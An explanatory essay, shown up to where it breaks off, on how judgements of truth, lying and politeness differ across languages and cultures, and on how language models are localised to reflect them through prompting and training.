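# How judgements of truth and acceptability differ between cultures, and how language models are localised to reflect them

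## What it means to evaluate a statement, and why models might be localised

To evaluate a statement is to judge whether it is true, a lie, offensive or appropriate. People in different countries agree on many such judgements and disagree on others, and linguists, philosophers and psychologists have run surveys and experiments to find out which. Their findings are now relevant to the design of large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, which learn to write from very large collections of text. People in Tehran, Jakarta and Toronto may expect different answers to the same question, so some companies and governments adapt models to one region. Localisation is any such adaptation, from adding a sentence of instructions to a new round of training. A regional model is one built or further trained for a single country, language or region.

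### Four questions about one remark

Suppose a guest who disliked the meal tells the host that it was delicious. *Lying and Politeness* (Terkourafi, 2018) gives nearly the same case as a typical white lie, an untruth that spares someone's feelings. One can ask whether the remark is true, whether it is a lie, whether it was right to say, and whether it would offend.

Whether the guest's remark is true depends on what it is about. It is false as a report of the guest's own experience, but it may be true as a claim about the food if everyone else at the table enjoyed it. The speaker's belief does not determine whether the statement is true. *The Definition of Lying and Deception* (2008), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, illustrates this with a short story by Jean-Paul Sartre, in which a prisoner tries to mislead his interrogators by telling them that a comrade is hiding in the cemetery.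 The comrade happens to be there, so the statement is true although the prisoner believed it false.

Philosophers disagree about what makes a statement a lie. Under the traditional definition in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, a person lies by telling someone else something the speaker believes to be false, intending that person to believe it. A guest who wants the host to believe an insincere compliment is therefore lying, while one who is only following etiquette and assumes the host will hear nothing more than thanks is telling a polite untruth. Terkourafi prefers a definition by the philosopher Jennifer Saul, which requires only that speakers say something they believe to be false, without metaphor, irony or a slip of the tongue, in a setting where listeners expect sincerity. This definition doesn't require an intention to deceive, so Terkourafi can count white lies as lies even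 when they fool nobody.

People may judge the remark a lie and still find it acceptable, meaning that they think a speaker may make it whether or not it is true. The philosopher Sissela Bok, whom Terkourafi quotes, observed that sparing another's feelings is so routine in some situations that someone who doesn't do it can seem indifferent. Honest criticism might well offend the host more than the compliment does. But Bok also warned that a lie that looks harmless to the speaker may look different to the person being lied to. A host who learns what the guest really thought might feel patronised.

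In practice, people also judge whether a statement is true separately from whether it is acceptable. Adha (2020), in *Indonesians do not believe in lying*, gave Indonesian speakers a story that the linguists Coleman and Kay had written to study the English word "lie". After a dismal dinner at his boss's house, a man called Sandi tells the hostess that it was a terrific party, without expecting her to believe him. On a scale from 1 (surely not a lie) to 7 (surely a lie), the 102 respondents whose answers Adha analysed rated the remark 5.25 on average. Many also thought that a lie can serve politeness. One wrote that Sandi was lying to himself but behaving politely towards his hosts. Another thought that he had no need to lie and should simply have thanked them for the dinner.

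### Why regions disagree

People in two countries may evaluate a statement differently because they have different beliefs about the facts. If two people were taught at school that an island belongs to different countries, they will disagree about a statement of who owns it, even if they mean the same thing by every word in it.

People from different cultures may also mean different things by words such as "lie" and "true". Weissman and Terkourafi (2018), in *Are false implicatures lies?*, describe an experiment by Danziger in which speakers of Mopan Maya, a language of Central America, treated an accidental false claim as a lie, while American participants did not. The two groups may have agreed about what the speaker knew and wanted, but differed in what their word for "lie" covers. A similar difference could affect a truth predicate, the word or phrase that a language uses to call a statement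 true, such as English "is true".

A third source is the norms about what one may say. At the end of a ride, an Iranian taxi driver may tell the passenger, "Be my guest this time." *We Politely Insist* (Gohari Sadr, Heidariasl and colleagues, 2025) explains that this offer is part of taarof, a Persian system of ritual politeness, and that the passenger should insist on paying. A foreigner who accepts the offer has understood the words but broken the norm. In the same study, a general politeness classifier labelled 84.5% of replies from Llama 3, an American model, polite or somewhat polite, but only 41.7% of the replies met Persian expectations in situations that called for taarof.

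A researcher can try to separate these causes by giving everyone the same facts and then replacing the disputed word with a plain description, such as "she said something she did not believe". Disagreement that remains after both changes probably concerns norms. In some cases the causes are hard to separate. Weissman and Terkourafi also cite work by Hardin in which Spanish speakers in eastern Ecuador considered a statement polite and not a lie, while it seemed a lie to English speakers. The Spanish word may have a narrower meaning, or people may hesitate to use an accusing word for conduct they approve of.

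### Country, language and culture

A country is a political territory, a language is a means of communication, and a culture is, loosely, the norms, values and habits that a group shares. The three often do not coincide. *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* (2024) points out that English does not carry a single set of values, and that in the Nordic countries several languages can express one culture. *Investigating Cultural Alignment of Large Language Models* (2024) adds the examples of French, spoken in both France and Senegal, and of Egyptians who give their opinions online in English.

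Researchers nonetheless tend to use country or language as a stand-in for culture. Of the 90 papers that *Towards Measuring and Modeling "Culture" in LLMs* (2024) reviewed, 37 used geographical region, 35 language and 17 both. The reasons are mostly practical. International surveys such as the World Values Survey report answers by country, a program can sort text by language far more easily than by the writer's values, and the two stand-ins correlate strongly when the regions are countries. The same review found the method useful for showing how poorly models represent non-Western practices, which is its usual purpose. *CultureMINE* (Chakraborty, Caplan and colleagues, 2026) later reviewed more than 375 papers and found that builders of cultural datasets still rely more on such stand-ins than on theories from social science.

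A national average hides differences between provinces, classes and generations, and a questionnaire about values captures only part of how people live. *Toward Culturally Grounded Natural Language Processing* (2026) therefore recommends treating each of these stand-ins as a partial measure of a culture. Testing a model in different languages adds another complication. A model that answers badly in a language may lack skill in that language, in which case its answers reveal little about the values it has absorbed. For that reason, *Self-Pluralising Culture Alignment for Large Language Models* sorted cultures by region and worked only in English.

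### How a model takes over judgements

A language model stores what it has learned as a very large set of numbers called weights. Training adjusts the weights to make some continuations of a text more probable and others less. *Controllable AI* (2026) divides training into three stages.

Pretraining is the first and by far the largest stage of training. Developers take a very large, general body of text and adjust the model's weights until it predicts that text well. Nobody labels any opinion as correct at this stage, but if most passages about dinner parties approve of the tactful guest, approving continuations become more probable. The same happens if most passages about an island take one side on who owns it. For well-known American models, the text has been overwhelmingly English. *Assessing Socio-Cultural Alignment and Technical Safety of Sovereign* (Chae, Kim and colleagues, 2025) puts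 the English share of the training data for GPT-3 and Llama 3 at roughly 92 to 95%.

Developers then train the model on instruction data, a much smaller collection of example requests with good answers. These examples affect how the model responds more than what it knows, and they can quickly set its stance on a disputed topic. Bhatia, Nayak and colleagues (2025), in *Value Drifts*, asked models 550 questions on eleven contested topics at intervals during training, and used another model to classify each answer as supporting, neutral or opposed. When a small Llama 3 model was trained on WildChat, a collection of real conversations with a chatbot, its average probability of giving a neutral answer about immigration rose by 0.38 and was close to its peak within the first 9% of the training steps. When the same model was trained on Alpaca, a set of machine-written task examples, the probability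 of a neutral answer hardly changed and that of a supportive answer rose by 0.15. The chatbot in the WildChat conversations was GPT-3.5, which tended to avoid taking sides, and the Llama model probably learned to do the same from its answers.

In the last stage of training, developers often use preference data. They show people, called raters, several answers to the same request and record which answer each rater prefers. In a common version, developers train a second model on these records to score answers. The estimated probability that a rater prefers answer A to answer B is σ(r(A) − r(B)), where r is the score and σ is a function that equals one half when the scores are equal and approaches 1 as A's lead grows. Developers then train the language model to favour answers with high scores. These scores depend on the raters' values, such as whether they prefer tactful or blunt answers.

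Preference data can teach a model a judgement only if the preferred and rejected answers differ on it. Bhatia and colleagues found that standard preference data rarely changed the stances models had learned from instruction data, because the preferred and rejected answers usually took similar stances. When they constructed pairs that clearly disagreed, the models' stances could change. Their experiments did not examine pretraining, so they do not show how much of a model's outlook comes from that stage.

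In *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?*, Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026) tested how closely models follow the mixture of opinions in their training data. They took American survey questions on which two groups, such as Democrats and Republicans, gave different majority answers. They built eleven training sets, with the first group's share of the answers rising from 0% to 100% in steps of ten percentage points, and trained models on them by five sequences of instruction and preference methods. Their agreement score is n₁ / (n₁ + n₂), where n₁ and n₂ count the model's answers that match the first and the second group's majority, so a model that exactly mirrored a 70% mixture would score 0.7. On questions whose content the training had covered, models that answered directly gave the majority view more often than it appeared in their training set. This preference also spread, more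 weakly, to questions outside the training set. Models that reasoned before answering stayed close to the mixture, so they still took on any imbalance in it. All the groups were American, and the results may differ somewhat for opinions that divide countries.

### Prompting and training as ways to localise

A prompt is the text that a model receives before it answers, including any standing instructions from the developer. In the prompt, a developer can name the user's country, write the instructions in the local language or attach documents about local customs. These changes can be quickly reversed because they do not alter the model's weights. Training changes the weights, so the new behaviour no longer depends on instructions in each conversation.

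The choice between them depends partly on what the model already knows. *Steering LLMs for Culturally Localized Generation* (2026) argues that if a model has knowledge of a culture but doesn't use it, better ways of drawing it out may be enough, whereas a real gap calls for new data or more training. *Localized Cultural Knowledge is Conserved and Controllable in Large Language Models* (2025) compared explicit prompts, which name the culture, with implicit ones, which leave the model to infer it. It also tested steering, which alters the model's internal signals while it writes. A general-purpose steering signal, averaged over many cultures, did better than implicit prompts but worse than explicit ones.

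Prompting in Persian and training on examples both helped models handle taarof. In situations that called for it, the Chinese model DeepSeek V3 behaved appropriately 36.6% of the time with English prompts and 68.6% with Persian ones, and the small Llama 3 model gained 12.8 percentage points from the same switch. Gohari Sadr and colleagues also trained that Llama model on examples of taarof, and reported improvements of 21.8% with instruction data and 42.3% with a preference method.

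The amount of training varies widely. A developer can add instruction or preference data to an existing model, continue its pretraining on new text, or build a model from scratch. *Buy versus Build an LLM* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) collects figures for governments on the computing involved. The Swiss public model Apertus, built from scratch, took about 6 million hours on specialised chips. A model of the same size in Singapore's SEA-LION series, which started from Llama, took about 76,000 hours.

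### The argument for regional models

Governments pay such sums for several reasons, including security, industrial policy and better service in neglected languages. The reason relevant to evaluation is cultural. Lu and colleagues warn that a government that relies on a foreign model may give up control over how the model treats sensitive subjects such as history and national identity, and they suggest that developers can fit a local model to local beliefs, taboos and customs. Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, told a government summit in 2024 that a country's own AI "codifies your culture, your society's intelligence, your common sense, your history". Chae and colleagues, who report the remark, think the trend rests on the strong assumption that home-grown models capture a country's language and culture better than foreign ones.

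Set out in steps, the argument runs as follows.

1. People in different regions evaluate some statements differently.
2. A language model takes over the evaluations in its training data and those of its raters.
3. A model should evaluate statements as the people it serves do.
4. Choosing data and raters region by region produces a model that does so.

The conclusion is that developers should build regional models from regionally chosen data.

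Premises 1, 2 and 4 are empirical. Surveys and experiments on people can test premise 1, controlled training runs like those of Liu and colleagues can test premise 2, and comparisons between finished regional models and local people can test premise 4. Premise 3 is a value judgement. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (2025) describes a version of the choice behind it, between cross-linguistic consistency, where a model gives the same judgement about the same case in every language, and folk consistency, where it gives the judgement that ordinary speakers of the language in use would give. The paper treats this choice as a matter of policy for developers. The conclusion is about what developers should do, so it does not follow from the three empirical premises alone.

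As worded, premise 3 applies to all four questions about the dinner guest, so it implies that a model should adopt local answers about what is true as well as about what is rude. Premise 4 is only that regional data are sufficient. To show that they are necessary, a defender of regional models would have to show that a well-written prompt cannot achieve the same result.

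## Whether "true" means the same in every language

If the Japanese or Mandarin word for "true" applied to different statements than the English word does, two people could agree on every fact and still disagree about which statements are true. The first premise of the argument for regional models would then hold even for plain matters of fact. A dictionary cannot settle the question, because a standard translation does not always keep the meaning. The Māori noun "mana", for instance, becomes "prestige", "authority" or "power" in English, depending on context. A few philosophers have therefore begun to give speakers of different languages the same short stories and ask whether what a character said was true.

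### Correspondence and coherence

According to the correspondence theory of truth, a statement is true if it matches reality. "It is true that Tom is at the party" then means that Tom is at the party, whatever anyone believes. According to the coherence theory, a statement is true if it fits a particular set of beliefs. Philosophers who defend this theory usually mean a large body of beliefs, but the experiments use only what the speaker knew at the time. The same sentence would then mean roughly that Tom is at the party according to what the speaker had good reason to believe.

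Some philosophers think that coherence suits arithmetic and law, where a statement such as "3 plus 2 equals 5" seems to be true because it fits a system of rules. For everyday facts, most have assumed that ordinary speakers use correspondence, calling a claim true if it matches reality. The two readings rarely give different answers in daily life, since well-founded beliefs are usually correct. To find out which one people use, an experimenter needs a case where a speaker has good grounds for a claim that turns out to be false.

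### The party and the sugar formula

Reuter (2024), in *The ambiguity of "true" in English, German, and Chinese*, gave two stories in random order to about 80 native speakers of each of the three languages. In one, Tom has told Maria that he will be at a party, so when Peter asks her whether Tom is there, she says yes. When Maria and Peter arrive, they learn that Tom changed his plans and stayed away. In the other, Jennifer tells a fellow student the chemical formula of sugar as her father taught it to her, and in class the next day they find out that it is wrong. After each story, participants were asked whether the answer was true or false. "False" fits the correspondence reading and "true" fits the coherence reading.

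Reuter and Brun had already found that English speakers split roughly evenly over stories like Maria's. Each participant in that work judged only one story, so perhaps half the population had one notion of truth and half had the other. The later work gave everyone two stories to test whether the same person would switch between the two notions.

| Language | Speakers | Maria's answer (party) is "true" | Jennifer's answer (sugar) is "true" | "True" for Maria, "false" for Jennifer |
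|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 79 | 47% (36–58) | 13% (5–20) | 37% |
| German | 80 | 51% (40–62) | 13% (5–20) | 43% |
| Mandarin | 79 | 72% (62–82) | 30% (20–41) | 47% |

The brackets show 95% confidence intervals. In all three languages, many more people called Maria's answer true than Jennifer's, and the gap was similar, at 34 percentage points in English, 39 in German and 42 in Mandarin. Reuter suggests several reasons for the gap but did not test them. A mistake about Tom matters little because the students are going to the party anyway, while a wrong formula could lose someone marks in an exam. Tom is also the best authority on his own plans, whereas Jennifer's father may know little chemistry. Or people may apply a stricter standard to scientific claims.

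Mandarin speakers, however, said "true" more often than English speakers in both stories, by 25 percentage points for the party and 18 for the sugar. The published percentages imply that 20 of the 79 Mandarin speakers called both answers true, compared with 8 of the 79 English speakers and 7 of the 80 German speakers. Differences this large are probably not due to chance alone. Reuter cautiously mentions the philosopher Hall's idea that Chinese conceptions of truth place more weight on authenticity.

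A further experiment in English gives reason to doubt that language explains the difference. Reuter gave another 80 English speakers a different pair of stories. In one, a scientist says that a new device is in the laboratory, not knowing that a burglar took it overnight. In the other, a scientist reports the distance to a galaxy from an experiment that an assistant had manipulated. This time 62.5% called the statement about the device true and 30% the statement about the galaxy. These figures are close to the Mandarin ones for the party and the sugar, so changing the stories in English shifted the answers about as much as changing the language from English to Mandarin. Two stories in Mandarin are too few to tell whether its speakers call justified mistakes true more often in general. They may, for example, have had more confidence in Jennifer's father.

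The choice of words may also have affected the level Reuter found. He translated the stories into Mandarin with a machine translator and then improved them with the help of a Mandarin-speaking university teacher. Mandarin has several expressions that correspond to "true", "real" or "correct", and he picked the pair of answers that sounded most common and natural.

All the participants came from Prolific, a website where people take part in studies for pay. This makes the groups more alike in some respects, such as experience with online surveys. But Mandarin speakers who use an English-language website may differ from most people in China, and many of them probably read English well. So the similar gap in three languages is better supported than the higher level in Mandarin, although both findings rest on one pair of stories outside English.

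### Objectionable statements in Japanese

The philosopher Masaharu Mizumoto has looked for differences instead in how people judge morally or politically objectionable statements. His first studies, published in 2022, compared English "is true" with two Japanese truth predicates, and "is correct" with its Japanese counterpart. The statements contained a contrastive conjunction such as "but". An example would be "He grew up in the countryside, but he is clever." Both halves may match the facts, while "but" insinuates that country people are usually not clever. Many philosophers of language would say that the insinuation makes the sentence unfair without making it false.

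Mizumoto found that a morally or politically objectionable element made Japanese speakers much less ready to call an utterance true, but did not have this effect on English speakers' use of "is true". With a different story, the large difference between the languages disappeared. He took the two results together as a sign that the objectionable element had caused the difference. If he is right, Japanese and English speakers should give similar answers about whether an inoffensive statement is true.

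The effect might have been explained by words that carry an attitude as well as factual content, such as "but" and insults, so Mizumoto (2024), in *The linguistic diversity of truth and correctness judgments*, tested other kinds of utterance in two further sets of studies. The moral or political element again influenced Japanese judgements of whether an utterance containing a pejorative was correct. It could also influence Japanese judgements of the truth and correctness of simple utterances, which had neither a pejorative nor a contrastive conjunction, so the effect does not depend on a special class of words.

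Mizumoto leaves open whether the cause is linguistic or psychological, and names three hypotheses. The semantic hypothesis is that the Japanese words differ in meaning from the English ones, and an utterance must be unobjectionable to be "true". The pragmatic hypothesis is that the words mean the same as in English, but Japanese speakers avoid calling an offensive remark true because they would seem to endorse it. The third, an error theory, is that the speakers misapply their own word, perhaps because their disapproval of the remark affects how they judge the facts.

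These hypotheses predict different answers to follow-up questions. Suppose Japanese participants could first say that they reject the speaker's attitude and then judge whether the remark is true. If they were only avoiding seeming to endorse the remark, many should then call it true. If the requirement is part of what the word means, they should still refuse. And if disapproval distorts their view of the facts, they should also give wrong answers to a plain question about what happened.

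Mizumoto earlier favoured the semantic hypothesis. In a 2020 talk, *A prolegomenon to the empirical cross-linguistic study of truth*, he described the project as preliminary and defended the hypothesis with what he called the argument from intra-linguistic variance. Presumably, the argument is that if two truth predicates within Japanese behave differently, the general attitudes of Japanese speakers cannot be the whole explanation. His later neutrality seems wiser, since two words of one language can also differ in how strongly they suggest endorsement. *Cross-linguistic disagreement as a conflict of semantic alignment norms in multilingual AI* (Mizumoto and colleagues, 2025) likewise lists truth as only a possible case of disagreement between languages, next to much stronger data on "knowing how".

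### Whether "true" has several meanings

Reuter concludes that "true" is ambiguous even when people talk about everyday facts. Poppy Mankowitz, a philosopher at the University of Bristol, disagrees. In *One “True” Meaning*, Mankowitz (2024) examines "true" with the tests linguists use to detect words with more than one meaning.

One test for whether a word has more than one meaning is to affirm and deny the same thing without contradiction. "That is a bank, but it isn't a bank" makes sense if the speaker is pointing at a lender's office far from any river, but "That is a mammal, but it isn't a mammal" never makes sense. "True" seems to behave like "mammal", because it sounds contradictory to say that "Chaplin is funny" is true but also not true. Another test joins two uses of a word in one sentence. "ATM machines are found in banks, and water voles are too" sounds odd. But it sounds normal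 to say that two things are true, that Chaplin is funny and that Chaplin died in 1977, although the first is a matter of taste and the second a fact. Mankowitz grants that the joining test can miss closely related meanings, such as "book" meaning a text and "book" meaning a printed copy.

These tests mostly address philosophers who think that "true" changes its meaning between facts and matters of taste, or in paradoxes such as "This sentence is not true". Mankowitz separately criticises the earlier experiments by Reuter and Brun. In two stories where a speaker's claim was justified but wrong, 59.6% and 56.8% of participants chose "true", and neither figure differed significantly from half. Such a split supports neither the correspondence theory nor the coherence theory. Mankowitz argues that it doesn't support the view that "true" is ambiguous either, because participants could have produced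 the same split if they were confused by a complicated task or answered arbitrarily.

Mankowitz also objects to asking participants "Was Robert's answer true or false?", because this may lead them to reflect on how the word "true" applies, when the researcher wants to observe them using it. She compares a study in which participants read about a female dog and then have to say whether it is "a dog" or "not a dog". Since "dog" can mean either the species or only its males, they might not know which meaning is intended. A better experiment would have a character say "That is a dog, but it isn't a dog" and let participants rate how natural the remark sounds. If the word is ambiguous, the ratings should be significantly above the middle of the scale.

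Reuter's comparison of three languages partly answers this criticism. As he expected, many people in all three languages changed their answer between the party case and the sugar case. Arbitrary answers would not produce such a regular difference. But he kept the wording that Mankowitz objects to, and people may change their answer without using two meanings of "true", for example by judging claims about parties less strictly than claims about chemistry.

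A later experiment showed how much depends on the wording. In *Truth and Perspective*, Ricciardi and Reuter gave English speakers either the party story or a similar one about a man who was supposed to be in Boston. Each participant answered one of six questions about truth. The analysis covers 435 people, all of whom had confirmed in a separate question that the absent man was not where the speaker had said.

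| Question, as worded for the party story | "Yes" |
|---|---|
| Did Maria speak in a true way about the subject matter? | 90% |
| Has Maria said the truth? | 74% |
| Is Maria's answer true? | 41% |
| Is it true what Maria said? | 40% |
| Is the statement enclosed within quotation marks true? | 17% |
| Is it true that Tom is at the party? | 3% |

Almost everyone used the correspondence reading when the question was about Tom and did not mention Maria. This counts against Reuter's first wording of his conclusion, that the phrase "it is true that" is ambiguous. In English, at least, the other reading seems to need a reference to a speaker or to the words spoken. About 76% of participants who answered "yes" reported taking the speaker's perspective, compared with 16% of those who answered "no". Those who answered "yes" also gave more importance to the speaker's honesty (3.65 against 2.81 on a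 five-point scale).

Ricciardi and Reuter consider four explanations. "True" may have two meanings, and mentioning the speaker may bring the second to mind. It may have one meaning that always depends on a perspective, as "tasty" means tasty to somebody. It may have one plain meaning that some participants stretch on the spot because they do not want to accuse an honest speaker of saying something false. Or participants may unconsciously replace "true" with "truthful". Mankowitz could accept either of the last two explanations and still hold that "true" has one fixed meaning.

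Other languages could help to test the "truthful" explanation. If it is right, the split should disappear in a language whose word for "honest" does not resemble its word for "true". Preliminary results from Reuter and Brun already provide some evidence against it, since English speakers showed a similar split over "correct", which does not resemble a word for "honest". The other three explanations are harder to tell apart, because linguists have no agreed criteria for deciding whether a word has several related meanings or one flexible meaning.

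Mankowitz argues about the English word, so even if she is entirely right, the question of whether words for truth mean the same across languages remains open. She notes that a philosopher could hold that two communities each have a single concept of truth and that the two concepts differ. If Mizumoto's semantic hypothesis were correct, English and Japanese would be such a case.

### Akan, Nahuatl and classical Chinese

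Scholars who study particular traditions have made bolder claims than the experimenters. Reuter's survey of this work includes Maffie and Wiredu. Maffie argues that the Nahuatl-speaking peoples of central Mexico lack a concept of truth, while Wiredu describes a notion of truth in Akan, a language of Ghana, that differs in detail from the English one. Hall associates truth in China with authenticity and self-realisation, and McLeod finds several coexisting conceptions of truth in classical Chinese philosophy.

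Others reject the idea that truth varies so much. The philosopher Alvin Goldman holds that it is uniform across cultures. Bo Mou examined early Chinese traditions, including Confucianism, Daoism and later Mohism, and found in all of them the idea that truth consists in capturing how things are (described by Pedersen, 2026, in *Asian Analytic Philosophy*). He thinks that people across cultures share this idea before they do any philosophy. A Daoist may describe the pursuit of truth as the pursuit of the dao, the order underlying the universe, but Mou thinks this elaborates the shared idea for a particular purpose rather than replacing it. The two sides disagree largely about how to interpret texts and traditions, and their answers are little guide to how a present-day speaker of Mandarin or Nahuatl would judge Maria's remark.

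Vocabulary offers another kind of evidence. Reuter cites a database in which 38 languages, from several unrelated families, have a single word for both "true" and "certain". He infers that the word in these languages more plausibly expresses agreement with existing beliefs. That inference is weak, because people can use one word for two ideas and still keep them apart. English speakers, for example, call both a sum and a decision "right", but they still distinguish being correct from being morally good.

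People in the same society also explain truth differently. In the 1930s the Norwegian philosopher Arne Næss interviewed people without philosophical training and found supporters of every major theory of truth among them. A scholar who compares one thinker from each culture could therefore mistake differences between individuals for differences between cultures.

### Asking raters in two languages

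Suppose a developer asks raters in two countries to check a chatbot's answers with the question "Is this answer true?", which is close to the wording that split English speakers. If the chatbot names a minister who resigned an hour ago, one rater may call the answer false, while another may call it true because it agrees with all the information the chatbot had. Nobody in these experiments judged a statement by a machine, so raters may be less generous to a chatbot than to Maria. But if they do call such answers true, and Mandarin speakers do so more often than English speakers, the ratings from the two countries will differ even though the raters agree on the facts.

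As a remedy, Ricciardi and Reuter recommend asking about the claim itself, as in "Is it true that this person is the minister?" Researchers have yet to test whether this wording removes the split in Mandarin or Japanese as thoroughly as in English. *The importance of being earnest*, a study of how experimenters elicit judgements of truth, also compared a range of questions and found that the answers differed in how far they reflected the facts or the speaker's evidence. A developer who translates a rating form should therefore check that the translated question measures the same thing as the original.

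The meaning of "yes" also needs checking. If the question is "Is this statement not true?", a Japanese rater who answers "hai", the usual word for yes, normally confirms that the statement is not true, while an English speaker's "yes" could mean either. Huang, Lu and Cai (2026), in *Same Judgment, Different Yes*, measured how this ambiguity affects language models' answers. They collected 1.1 million replies from eight models in six languages, mostly to questions about whether a character in a short story had acted wrongly. A fixed rule converted the opening "yes" or "no" into a judgement, and another model inferred the judgement from the whole sentence. The two methods disagreed on 3.3% of replies to plain questions and 31.3% of replies to negative questions such as "Wasn't what Finn did wrong?" The study did not test human raters, but the answering conventions come from human languages,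 and a rating form without negative questions avoids the problem.

Mizumoto's results suggest that a Japanese rater may decline to call a statement true when it is accurate but offensive. A single true-or-false label hides that reason, so the developer can ask separately whether things are as the statement describes and whether it is acceptable to say so. If Japanese and English raters agree on the facts and differ only on acceptability, the two versions of the model should rely on the same facts but follow different norms about what is acceptable to say. If the semantic hypothesis is right, this becomes more complicated, because a Japanese label of "not true" could be correct in Japanese but wrong when translated into English.

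## When a statement counts as a lie, and when it is right to make it

Maria believed Tom was at the party when she said he was, so few English speakers would call her a liar, whether or not they think her answer was true. Calling a statement a lie partly judges the speaker. People in two cultures may therefore agree that a statement is false but disagree about whether it is a lie, or whether it was wrong to make it.

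### The elements of a typical lie

The linguists Coleman and Kay, who wrote the story of the dismal dinner party, held that English speakers judge a statement by how closely it resembles a typical lie. In a typical lie, the statement is false, the speaker believes it to be false, and the speaker intends to deceive. A statement with only one or two of these three elements may still count as a lie, though a less clear one. To find out how much each element matters, they wrote eight stories that combine the elements in different ways. The table shows five of the stories as Erut (2021) adapted them in *Lying*, an anthropological study.

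| Story | False? | Speaker believes it false? | Speaker intends to deceive? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Moe eats Juliet's cake and blames the dog | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Sam thanks his hostess for a "terrific" party that nobody enjoyed | Yes | Yes | No |
| Katerina claims to be ill to avoid a test, then turns out to have a fever | No | Yes | Yes |
| A nurse confuses two charts and tells the doctor the wrong injury | Yes | No | No |
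| Johana, asked if she has seen her ex-boyfriend, says that he has been ill, which is true, but she went on a date with him the night before | No | No | Yes |

The Americans in the original study gave most weight to the speaker's belief, then to the intention to deceive, and little to whether the statement was false. Other researchers translated the stories, and *Lying Without Saying Something False?* (Reins, Wiegmann and colleagues, 2021) summarises their results. Saudi participants gave the same ranking as the Americans. In Ecuador and Spain, belief still came first, but falsity mattered more than the intention to deceive. In Japan and Indonesia, falsity came first. Taken at face value, these rankings suggest that an Indonesian listener cares most about whether the statement is false, and an American about what the speaker believed.

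Erut gives good reason to doubt them, because the earlier researchers mostly ranked the elements by comparing the average ratings of single stories, without testing whether the differences could be due to chance. With collaborators in ten countries, Erut gave all eight stories to 1,307 people in eleven languages and estimated the effect of each element statistically. Erut excluded one sample from the comparison, of Shipibo speakers in Peru, because their answers were inconsistent, perhaps because the interviewers had to translate from Spanish as they went. In every other sample, participants rated Moe's excuse the clearest lie and a plain true answer the least like a lie, and all three elements made them more likely to say that the speaker had lied.

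The order of importance still varied. The three elements had clearly different weights in Morocco and Ukraine, but roughly equal ones in China, Korea, Peru and the United States. The supposed contrast between Ecuador and the United States disappeared, and participants in the two countries put the stories in almost the same order. Erut's design also has a weakness. Each combination of elements appears in only one story, so Sam's thanks and the nurse's mistake differ in much more than what the speaker believed. The comparison between countries is more reliable than the estimated weight of any one element, because everyone judged nearly the same stories.

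### Misleading someone with the truth

Johana's answer is true, but it suggests that she has not seen her ex-boyfriend. Linguists call this kind of suggestion an implicature, which is something a speaker conveys without literally saying it. Many philosophers, including Saul, hold that a speaker who deceives this way misleads but does not lie.

Ordinary people in many countries often disagree with these philosophers. *Are the Concepts of Truth and Lying Shared Across Cultures?* reports an experiment with 3,660 people from Chile, China, Germany, Israel, Japan, Mexico, South Africa, Spain, the United Kingdom and the United States. They judged statements that were literally true but implied something false, saying whether each speaker had lied and whether the speaker had said something true or false. People called some of these statements lies, or even false, because of what they implied, and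 the pattern of answers was very similar in all ten countries.

Reins and colleagues compared Russians and Britons in more detail. In one of their stories, Emma has bought a house with money inherited from her mother, and has also won the lottery. When an acquaintance asks how she could afford the house, she wants to hide the inheritance. In one version, she replies that last year she won the lottery and bought the house. In another, she only remarks that winning the lottery lets people buy the houses they have always dreamt of. In a third, she says nothing and shows a photograph of herself with a giant lottery cheque.

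The participants were 300 people in Britain, 136 students in Moscow and 97 Russians who mostly lived in Western countries. All three groups generally agreed that a person can lie by a false implicature or even by showing a photograph, but they were less sure about remarks like the one on dream houses, which mislead only because of the question they answer. The Moscow students gave somewhat lower lie ratings than the British. The largest gap, for deceptive actions such as showing the photograph, was about a third of a standard deviation. The students also found the deceptions less misleading, so they may have given lower lie ratings because they thought Emma's listener was less deceived, not because they had a different idea of lying.

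Within one language, judgements of what counts as a lie vary a great deal from story to story. Wiegmann and co-authors gave 400 people fourteen stories with deceptive implicatures, and participants rated ten of them as lies. The ratings closely followed how far participants thought the speaker had vouched for the implied claim. Weissman and Terkourafi, using other examples, found that participants strongly rated only a couple of types of false implicature as lies. A researcher who used different stories in two countries could easily mistake a difference between the stories for a cultural one.

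### Good reasons for a claim

Honesty also involves taking care over what one says. A claim is assertible if it is appropriate for a speaker to state, given what the speaker knows or believes. According to a leading view in philosophy, people should state only what they know, which rules out every false claim, even one the speaker had good reason to believe. Other philosophers think a well-supported belief is enough, and a few think any sincere belief is enough.

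*Norms of assertion in the United States, Germany, and Japan* (Kneer, 2021) tested these views in two experiments. In the first, Bob has good reason to believe that his colleague Jill drives an American car, but she has switched to a German one. 80% of Americans, 75% of Germans and 83% of Japanese answered that Bob should say she drives an American car. Even more people approved when Jill still had the American car, so truth made some difference, but most people did not require it.

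In the second experiment, a woman at an airport asks Carlos which gate the flight to Paris leaves from, and he tells her gate 24. If Carlos had found the flight on the departure list, at least 96% of participants in each country approved of his answer. If he had only a hunch, 12% of Americans, 7% of Germans and 2% of Japanese approved. The differences between countries were not statistically significant in either experiment. Kneer concludes that the norm in all three countries allows people to state what they have good reason to believe, and that the public objects to misinformation more because the speaker had no grounds for it than because it is false.

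The Japanese answers are compatible with the claim that Japanese people care mainly about whether a statement is false, though they fit it poorly. People may judge it appropriate to say something false that they have good reason to believe, even if their word for "lie" covers such mistakes.

### Honest mistakes and failed predictions

Kneer cautioned that researchers still had to test small-scale societies, where most people know one another and norms can differ considerably from those of industrial countries. The sharpest known differences over lying come from such communities. The anthropologist Eve Danziger told a story to 15 Mopan Maya speakers in Belize and 13 Americans (Danziger 2010, reproduced in Speranza 2011, *Danziger on Grice*). In the story, a man who wants to get drunk tells his wife that he is going to see his younger brother. She believes him and repeats it to her mother.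 On the road to the liquor shop, the man unexpectedly meets his brother.

| Was it a lie? | Americans who said yes | Mopan speakers who said yes |
|---|---|---|
| The husband's statement, when he set out to drink | 13 of 13 | 15 of 15 |
| The wife's statement to her mother, which she believed | 0 of 13 | 13 of 15 |
| The husband's statement, once he had met his brother | 13 of 13 | 2 of 15 |

The two groups agreed about the ordinary lie but gave nearly opposite answers about the other two cases. Even the two Mopan speakers who still accused the husband at the end appealed to the facts, arguing that his words remained false because he had met his brother by accident and had not gone to see him.

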